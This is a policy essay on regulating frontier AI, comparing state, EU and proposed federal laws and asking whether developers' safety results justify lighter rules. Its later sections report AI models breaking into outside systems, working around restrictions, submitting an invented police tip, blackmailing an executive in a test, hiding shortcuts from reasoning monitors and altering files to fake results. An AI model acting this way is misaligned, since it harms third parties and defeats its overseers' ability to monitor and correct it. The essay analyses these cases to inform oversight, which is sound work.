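California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk and how they protect the model from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

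SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk thresholds. If a developer's framework promises extra safeguards on any model that helps amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, releasing such a model without them breaks the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A rival whose framework sets a much higher threshold could lawfully release the same model without them. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The main check on this is publication, since a developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

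New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 went further by barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawmakers dropped this general duty when they rewrote the Act to resemble California's.

Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new requirements. Connecticut passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The Illinois audits address the problem of staff ignoring plans, as happened at the ConAgra beef plant. But they check compliance, so a developer with a weak framework can pass by following it.

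### Europe's lighter duties for "similarly safe" models

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

The Code is also management-based, but it is more demanding than the state laws. A developer must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that level, with a safety margin. It must also normally bring in qualified outside evaluators. Deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

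The Code's safety chapter also lightens some duties because of a measured result, which none of the American state laws does. A developer can skip the outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the safe reference model. The reference model must have been through the full assessment with acceptable risks, and the developer must know it well. The new model must then meet three conditions:

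- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards would raise the risk.

The benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, so lower scores are better. A company's new flagship model will usually score higher than its last one and fail the second condition, so the relief goes mainly to smaller or cheaper versions of models the company has already assessed. This is sensible, but it gives the developers closest to the frontier little relief for the models that worry regulators most.

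This differs from the relief that airlines earn under ETOPS in two ways. The evidence is a comparison of test scores before release instead of engine-hours in service, and the developer decides for itself whether the conditions are met, although it has to justify its conclusion to the European Commission's AI Office. A regulator that wanted firmer evidence for the lighter duties could ask outside evaluators to rerun the benchmarks on a random sample of exempt models, much as Ofsted could have revisited a sample of exempt schools.

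### Voluntary promises in Washington

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as largely voluntary. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding". A White House task force has since told the companies to hire their outside auditors by 31 December.

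An outside auditor needs a standard to audit against. If that standard is the company's own plan, the accord amounts to the Illinois law without the penalty. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, objects that voluntary limits are hard to sustain because a company that slows down for safety falls behind one that does not. That argument is stronger for promises that set a company back, such as delaying a release, than for easy ones, such as publishing a document.

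In June 2026 the government nevertheless restricted Anthropic's Fable model, and it later lifted the restriction, without a published standard for either decision. Anthropic had not earned any lighter rules that could be withdrawn, so this was tightening only in a loose sense. The FAA also used its own judgement when it took back Boeing's authority over 737 MAX certificates, but it told Boeing the conditions for regaining that authority. Without a published standard, other developers cannot tell which test results would lead to a similar restriction or what would end it.

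Some secrecy can be justified, because explaining exactly how a model is dangerous may help people misuse it. The government could still publish the kind of result that triggers a restriction and the kind of evidence that lifts it, while keeping the details confidential.

### What the FRONTIER Act would measure

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would sort developers into tiers by size. The tiers below come from the bill's July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

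| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Write, publish and follow a framework, hire a yearly auditor, and report risks from internal use |
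| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body, to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

A developer cannot move to a lighter tier through a good record, because the tiers depend only on computing power and money. The regulator, a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that company would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

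The yearly auditor would check whether a developer follows its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It uses almost the same definition of catastrophe as SB 53, with the harm arising through weapons, attacks or crimes the model commits without supervision, or the model's escape from control.

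These invented figures illustrate how this benchmark might work. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion, and the one catastrophe it could cause would kill 100,000 people. If an IVO values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $1 trillion. A 4 percent chance of that catastrophe means an expected loss of $40 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model would pass. A model with ten times the benefits could pass with a 40 percent chance of the same catastrophe.

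The definition allows this literal reading, though an IVO need not adopt it and few would approve a model with odds like those. Unlike ETOPS, which limits engine shutdown rates, the definition sets no upper limit on risk. It would also let a developer skip a cheap safeguard if the model's total benefits were large enough. Those benefits would go mostly to the developer and its users, while strangers would bear much of the risk. The benchmark is still better than nothing, because it makes somebody ask whether the safeguards are good enough.

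The bill also leaves much of the work to the IVO, because it states a requirement in words but sets no numerical criterion or test. Each IVO would propose its own metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find its plan adequate before granting a licence.

Even then, the July bill would require a very large developer to undergo the assessment but would not clearly require it to pass. The Under Secretary could write rules on when a developer must correct a fault. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend its development, release or internal use.

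These emergency orders are the best-drafted part of the bill. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to state each order's basis and the conditions for ending it, which the government did not publish in the Fable case. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The short terms would put pressure on officials as well as the company, since a danger that took a year to understand would require several renewals.

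The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Its sponsors aimed that clause at SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November under which stronger state laws would survive. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

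The change matters for relief because, if federal law is only a minimum, a federal regulator could lighten its own rules for a developer with a good record but not California's. CCIA, a trade group that represents large technology companies, wants a single national standard. That would make relief simpler to grant, but it would also make it harder for any state to correct a mistake in granting it.

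### Two stronger bills

Two rival proposals appeared in Congress in the weeks that followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act and finds a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, the government could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

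Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, with IVOs doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company that failed to meet the standard would lose money immediately because it could not sell the model. Officials could base approval on a good plan, a list of safeguards or a test score, and the developer's freedom would depend on which of these they required.

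The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would use all four kinds of rule. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, which are management-based. Models would also have to meet safety standards set by the government, and government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, including internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

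The draft's most unusual power is prescriptive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a limit makes sense only if officials doubt that anyone can measure the safety of a fast-improving model.

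Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is a long delay for AI, though regulators would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards.

The table sorts the American and European measures by their main provisions.

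| Kind of rule | Adopted | Proposed in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Deadlines for incident reports in SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code | Limits on the pace of development in SAFE |
| Performance-based | None as a requirement, though benchmark scores lighten some duties under the EU Code | Government safety standards in SAFE, depending on how officials write them |
| Management-based | SB 53, RAISE, Illinois's audits, the EU Code and the voluntary White House accord | Frameworks and audits in FRONTIER, and frameworks in SAFE |
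| General duty or liability | None written specifically for frontier models | Liability in SAFE, with FRONTIER's weighing of benefits and risks close to a general duty |

### Which incidents count

Frontier developers already have to report some safety incidents, and a regulator could later use those reports to decide whether to grant or withdraw lighter rules. How useful they are depends on whether the law also covers precursors, the warning signs that come before harm. SB 53 mostly requires reports after harm has occurred. Developers must report the theft of a model, or loss of control over it, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is harmed, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

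The FRONTIER Act would cover unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and any loss of control, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This is closer to ETOPS, which counts shutdowns of a single engine.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and it involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

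Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The breach that prompted the bill appears to meet neither condition. SB 53 would not have treated it as a loss of control either, because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act probably would have, because its loss-of-control clause makes no exception for tests.

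The exception is understandable because evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose. A duty to report every instance would overwhelm the regulator with reports and might discourage developers from testing hard. But the exception should cover only behaviour that stays within the test. If an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the test has failed to contain it, and that failure is the kind of precursor a regulator most needs to know about.

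### Private verifiers

Under the IVO model, the government states the goal and licenses private bodies, which choose the tests and compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has long argued for markets of this kind. Supporters of such markets think private verifiers could attract technical staff and update their methods faster than an agency can amend a rule. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, told the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases.

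New Zealand's leaky buildings are a warning because owners could choose a lenient private certifier. A frontier developer would also choose and pay its verifier, and AI is a less familiar technology than the synthetic stucco used on many of those buildings.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated part of this. An IVO would have to show independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding sources, and GAO, Congress's auditor, would report on the market every year. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, so the licence would depend partly on results. An IVO could avoid revocation by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

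That exception is fair, but it encourages IVOs to recommend too many corrections, since one that recommends fifty is better protected than one that recommends only the two that matter. The larger problem is that catastrophes are rare, so an IVO with lax methods could verify models for years without a visible failure, and developers would have reason to prefer it in the meantime. The trigger will work only if someone else regularly checks a sample of the IVO's work.

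California has gone furthest with the idea. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let developers use a model's verification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the signed law as a framework for assessing safety and risk, and mentions no such defence. If the final law dropped the defence, developers would seek verification mainly for their reputation or their customers, and good results would not earn them lighter treatment in law.

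Losing the defence in court would be reasonable if it got the system started. The defence gives a developer relief as soon as the verifier approves its model, before the model has any record of use. It would also have weakened a victim's claim after an accident had cast doubt on the verifier's judgement. Virginia has been more cautious than California and passed a law to study the IVO approach first.

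California may soon require more. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a group that included Hadfield. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing from training through release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. SB 53 lets developers choose the level of risk themselves, and they would lose that choice if lawmakers adopted these proposals.

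### What kind of rule AI needs

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that governments should regulate what AI systems do, not how developers build them. AI changes quickly, so a rule about how to train or test a model can be outdated before it takes effect. Existing laws cover many harms, such as fraud and discrimination, whatever technology causes them. The argument is strong for harms like these, which happen one at a time and which a court can put right.

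The case for penalizing harm after it occurs is much weaker for catastrophes. A rule that takes effect only after 100,000 deaths comes too late to prevent them, and no company could pay for them. Liability can still help if the prospect of ruin makes managers careful, but a company that a $100 billion claim would bankrupt has little more to fear from a $1 trillion one. A regulator following R Street's approach would need a result it could measure before the disaster. It would then be writing tests for developers, which begins to look like regulating the process.

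Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum reach a different conclusion in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed barriers, so regulators should use management-based rules. They compare these rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but requires a person to hold on and pay attention. Developers could likewise try new methods as long as they kept looking for risks and managing them.

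This follows from Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rules, which applies where harm is hard to measure and firms differ from one another. The harm from frontier AI is hard to measure, but the firms may not differ much, because the handful of companies that build frontier models use broadly similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. A regulator might therefore be able to prescribe some precautions for all of them, such as security against the theft of models.

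Regulators also need staff who can judge firms' plans. The US offshore regulator struggled to hire such people, and an AI regulator would compete with companies that can pay its best staff several times as much. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier systems safely, because nobody yet knows the best precautions well enough to write specific rules. Regulators would build up expertise while closely overseeing how developers interpret the principles, and would add specific rules as good practice became clear. This is a better guide to timing than either of the other positions. It is weakest at the start, when principles constrain developers least and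 regulators know least, as in New Zealand's building industry.

Some developers now want firmer rules. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed safety thresholds that a company must meet before it can advance its models further, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to build a successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The thresholds would be performance-based, while the wait would be a prescribed step that applies however well a model scores. Six weeks earlier, critics had attacked a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The company's idea of a good law may therefore still be changing.

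*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for a binding standard of adequacy, which would require developers to have good enough safeguards as well as a framework. ARI is right that this requirement is missing. A developer could comply with the July bill, SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois audit requirements and still have inadequate safeguards. A binding standard would fix this, but only if the law also says how much risk is too much and who decides when a model has exceeded that limit. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with risks leaves the limit undefined and leaves most of the judgment about whether a model exceeds it to the verifiers.

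## Judging whether an AI developer's safety results are good enough

Even a law with a clear limit on risk would need evidence that a developer stays below it. Suppose a developer has such evidence and asks for lighter process rules in return, such as fewer audits or a shorter assessment of each new model. Its argument needs five premises:

1. The results measure the danger.
2. Results from tests hold in use.
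3. Results for one model carry over to the next.
4. Somebody notices failures in time to tighten the rules again.
5. The regulator can relax the process rules without losing the evidence.

The ETOPS rules for twin-engine aircraft come close to meeting all five. Airlines count engine shutdowns, a precursor to accidents, in ordinary flight and must report a high rate promptly. Each new design needs its own approval, and airlines approved for longer diversions must still count shutdowns.

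### Do the results measure the danger?

In its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic tried to show that the models it had on 15 July were safe. Part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. It concluded that the risk was low.

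Much of the argument is that Anthropic would have seen severe misalignment and has not. This depends heavily on the opening claim that the models are unlikely to be able to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. The NRC relied on a similar assumption when it rated Davis-Besse a good performer.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, reviewed this part of the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they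 thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they saw only the internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

For a regulator, the reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is like the 400-litre tank that is exempt from a rule because it is small. The exemption makes sense while the tank stays small, but it isn't evidence that the owner is careful. Anthropic could fairly answer that the public is equally safe either way. That is true for the July models, but lighter rules would apply to whatever the company builds next.

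A conclusion can also be right when the evidence offered for it is poor. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim relied partly on a survey of how the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

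By autumn the disagreement was about where a threshold lay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI assistance. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval extends well below and well above 2, so the estimate does not clearly show whether the pace has doubled.

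In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that after METR's estimate Anthropic had no basis for confidence that its November model was still under the threshold. He is right, although the estimate is also consistent with the model being under it. A regulator would have to say in advance who bears the burden of proof when an estimate's uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

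### What a strong result looks like

Anthropic has also published results that take far less judgement to assess, though they concern ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a program verification firm, in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

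The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement, for example that the program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It then wrote a proof that the statement holds for the compiled code, the version the processor runs. Rocq, a separate program that checks proofs, confirmed each one. Anyone relying on the result therefore has to trust Rocq, the statement and the description of the machine on which the code runs, but not Claude. Where a bug made a statement false, Claude repaired the code and proved the statement for the repaired version.

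Fuzz tests had missed some of these bugs for years. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Earlier proofs of this kind took experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Each proof still covers only what its statement covers, so a program can meet its statement and still do something harmful that the statement never mentioned. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude proved its statements for 239 entry points, about two for each library, and only for single-threaded RISC-V programs in a modelled version of Linux.

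A regulator cannot yet ask for a proof like this about a frontier model's conduct, because nobody has found a way to state "this model never helps to cause a catastrophe" as exactly as "this program never writes outside its own memory". Proofs could usefully strengthen the software that confines a model during testing, but they would not have prevented the four cases, disclosed in 2026, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, which a proof that the software had no memory errors would not have revealed.

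In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' claims about this risk, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute.

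More limited harms are easier to measure, but a regulator can still measure the wrong thing. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned developers against judging safety by how often a model refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on that measure and fail the people who most needed help. The company recommends measuring both harmful answers and needless refusals, and checking automatic graders against human experts. These are ordinary solutions to a problem of test design like those vehicle regulators faced.

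### Do test results hold in use?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes how this monitoring can fail. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

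Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards, yet would have reported a large improvement. Some workers at OSHA's VPP sites described a similar effect when managers used injury targets to discourage them from reporting injuries. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to defeat the test, but nobody at Google intended the result, so a regulator who looked only for evidence of cheating would have found none there.

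Encouragingly, Google noticed the unmentioned shortcuts. It could count them only because it had some way to detect them without the model's help, and it cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. This kind of independent check is feasible when somebody can inspect the finished work, but it is much harder when a model might have made a safety experiment fail on purpose, because experiments often fail anyway.

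Models may also act differently when they can tell that they are being tested, and a good score may reflect familiarity with the test. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a test set in a fictional company, where Claude Opus 4 had few alternatives and tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, after changes to training, several later models never attempted blackmail in the same test. It cautioned that knowledge of the test might have affected the result, and that passing it did not guarantee safety in other situations.

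OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study that directly compared tests with real use. The models studied often reason about what a test is looking for, and they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had some reason to expect the opposite, since a model that knows it is being observed might behave better. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

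The test ranked the models roughly correctly but gave the wrong rates. A test that ranks models correctly can support the EU Code's lighter duties for a "similarly safe" model, which depend on a comparison with an earlier model. But a limit like ETOPS's one engine shutdown in 50,000 hours requires an accurate rate, so a developer that wanted lighter rules under such a limit would have to supply data from production.

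Richard Hanania objects in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026) that tests make models look worse than they are, and compares the alarming results to crash tests of cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed. The comparison works for a product that customers only ever receive with its safeguards attached. Anthropic did run its security tests without the safeguards it builds into released models, but Claude broke into systems belonging to real organisations, which were therefore exposed to the model without those safeguards. Developers also use their strongest models internally for months before anyone else does, and a regulator concerned with that period needs to know how the models behave with the safeguards the company has in place at that time.

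### Do results carry over to the next model?

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This kind of evidence is better than a written biology quiz because it measures what people can do in the lab.

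A trial of that size could still miss a substantial effect. If half the novices had AI help and it raised the share who finished from 10 percent to 20 percent, the trial would have had only about a 40 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The result is therefore evidence against very large effects, but only weak evidence against moderate ones.

It also describes models that developers were already replacing. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic first had models of its much stronger Mythos class in February 2026, the month the trial appeared. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published that September, Anthropic treated that newer model as reaching the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns weapons that already exist in some form. In a reply Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei also cited "concerning results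 in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves people's performance, as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

The trial and the threshold judgement are consistent. They concern different models, and a company may sensibly add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger. Together they show why a regulator should not have granted relief in September based on the trial, even though the trial was sound and only seven months old.

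Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In one exercise, teams of people worked with the model on scientific problems, and graders estimated how long the teams' reports would have taken to reproduce without it. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how novel its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement but asks how high the estimate would have had to be to change it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. With no number fixed beforehand, each increase of this size can look modest.

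Developers answer that small steps make the problem manageable. Jan Leike, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left AI safety work because current methods seemed likely to suffice, says that progress has been extremely smooth and that developers can fail many times and learn from it. If they are right, a good result for one model is decent evidence about its immediate successor. Anthropic is less sure in its own assessment, where it lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

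Smooth progress would also have to be slow enough for evidence about one model to be gathered before newer models replace it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR's reviews of the July assessment came out on 20 October and 5 November, by which time at least one newer model, and probably two, had finished training. Aircraft engines stay in service for decades, so the FAA can collect 250,000 engine-hours of evidence and then rely on it for years.

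METR has proposed assessing companies at regular intervals instead of assessing each model at its public release. METR (2026) reports that one such assessment gave its researchers broad enough access to bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Regular assessments suit developers that use their strongest models internally long before releasing them. Between assessments, which may be months apart, a regulator would still have to rely on earlier results and assume that nothing important has changed, but for a shorter period.

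### Does anyone notice failures in time?

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found them and how it missed a fourth. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The tests told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because the tests were misconfigured.

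The company had searched about 141,000 test records, called transcripts, in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It used AI agents to speed up the search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR. It included an incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that the company had not overlooked many incidents of this type. Like Boeing's search for earlier door-plug openings, it could only find failures that left a particular trace. It would have missed a model that did damage without the internet,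 for instance by altering the company's own research.

A regulator also has to define what counts as exposure before calculating a failure rate. Three incidents in the 141,000 transcripts of the first search is a rate of one in 47,000. Four incidents in 481 million runs is a rate of one in 120 million, but most of those runs gave the model little or no opportunity to reach anyone else's system. A developer that could choose the denominator could report a failure rate more than 2,000 times lower without changing its models.

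In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to create and run examples of how to use web pages. According to Exame, it found a page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip through the page's form. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms.

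The Philadelphia police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported that October. Anthropic described the impact of all the cases as minimal. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

In one view, this system works. The company found the incidents, told those affected, published them and tightened its own procedures. OpenAI has done likewise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* reports that OpenAI took an unreleased model offline and built new safeguards after the model repeatedly got round restrictions during internal use. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that, after its agent's breach of Hugging Face caught officials unawares, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it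 would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

Those responses came after the event, and the harm was small for reasons the companies did not control, such as a spam filter stopping the false tip. Mowshowitz complains that developers may keep fixing each new symptom while the models' tendency to break restrictions remains. The incident record would then show a run of small, quickly fixed problems, as it would under a healthy reporting system. A regulator could tell the two apart by checking whether incidents of the same kind recur after a fix, as the NRC tries to do with its cross-cutting themes.

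Safety results would be harder to judge if models concealed their misbehaviour. In a simulated research task that Exame describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. In one run it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work. The researchers warned that 20 runs of a scenario chosen to provoke failures cannot support a ranking of models. Still, a developer's count of incidents would leave out this kind of failure. OpenAI concedes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

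### Can a regulator relax the rules and keep the evidence?

The incident from January came to light because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. If a regulator had already excused the company from outside evaluation because of its good record, the incident might have gone unnoticed and the record might still look good. Ofsted had the same difficulty with its exempt schools, because the inspections it stopped were its best evidence of whether they still deserved the exemption.

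A rule against training on a model's written reasoning is a process rule because it dictates how a developer works, and a developer with excellent results might ask to be exempt from it. But the Google case suggests that breaking the rule can make the results look better while making them less informative. Developers' own thresholds raise a similar problem. Anthropic's August assessment records changes to its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. If developers did not have to publish such changes, an outsider could not tell whether a model had stayed below a threshold or the company had changed it.

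Access for outsiders matters most, and developers already limit it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let the reviewers share their highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster.

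That is a real drawback, and a regulator could address it by reading the evidence in confidence. But Cotra argues that publication, unlike confidential review, lets other scientists check the evaluators, lets rival companies copy successful methods, and reduces what a company gains by hiring a friendly evaluator. This outside scrutiny is more important for an IVO paid by the developer than for METR.

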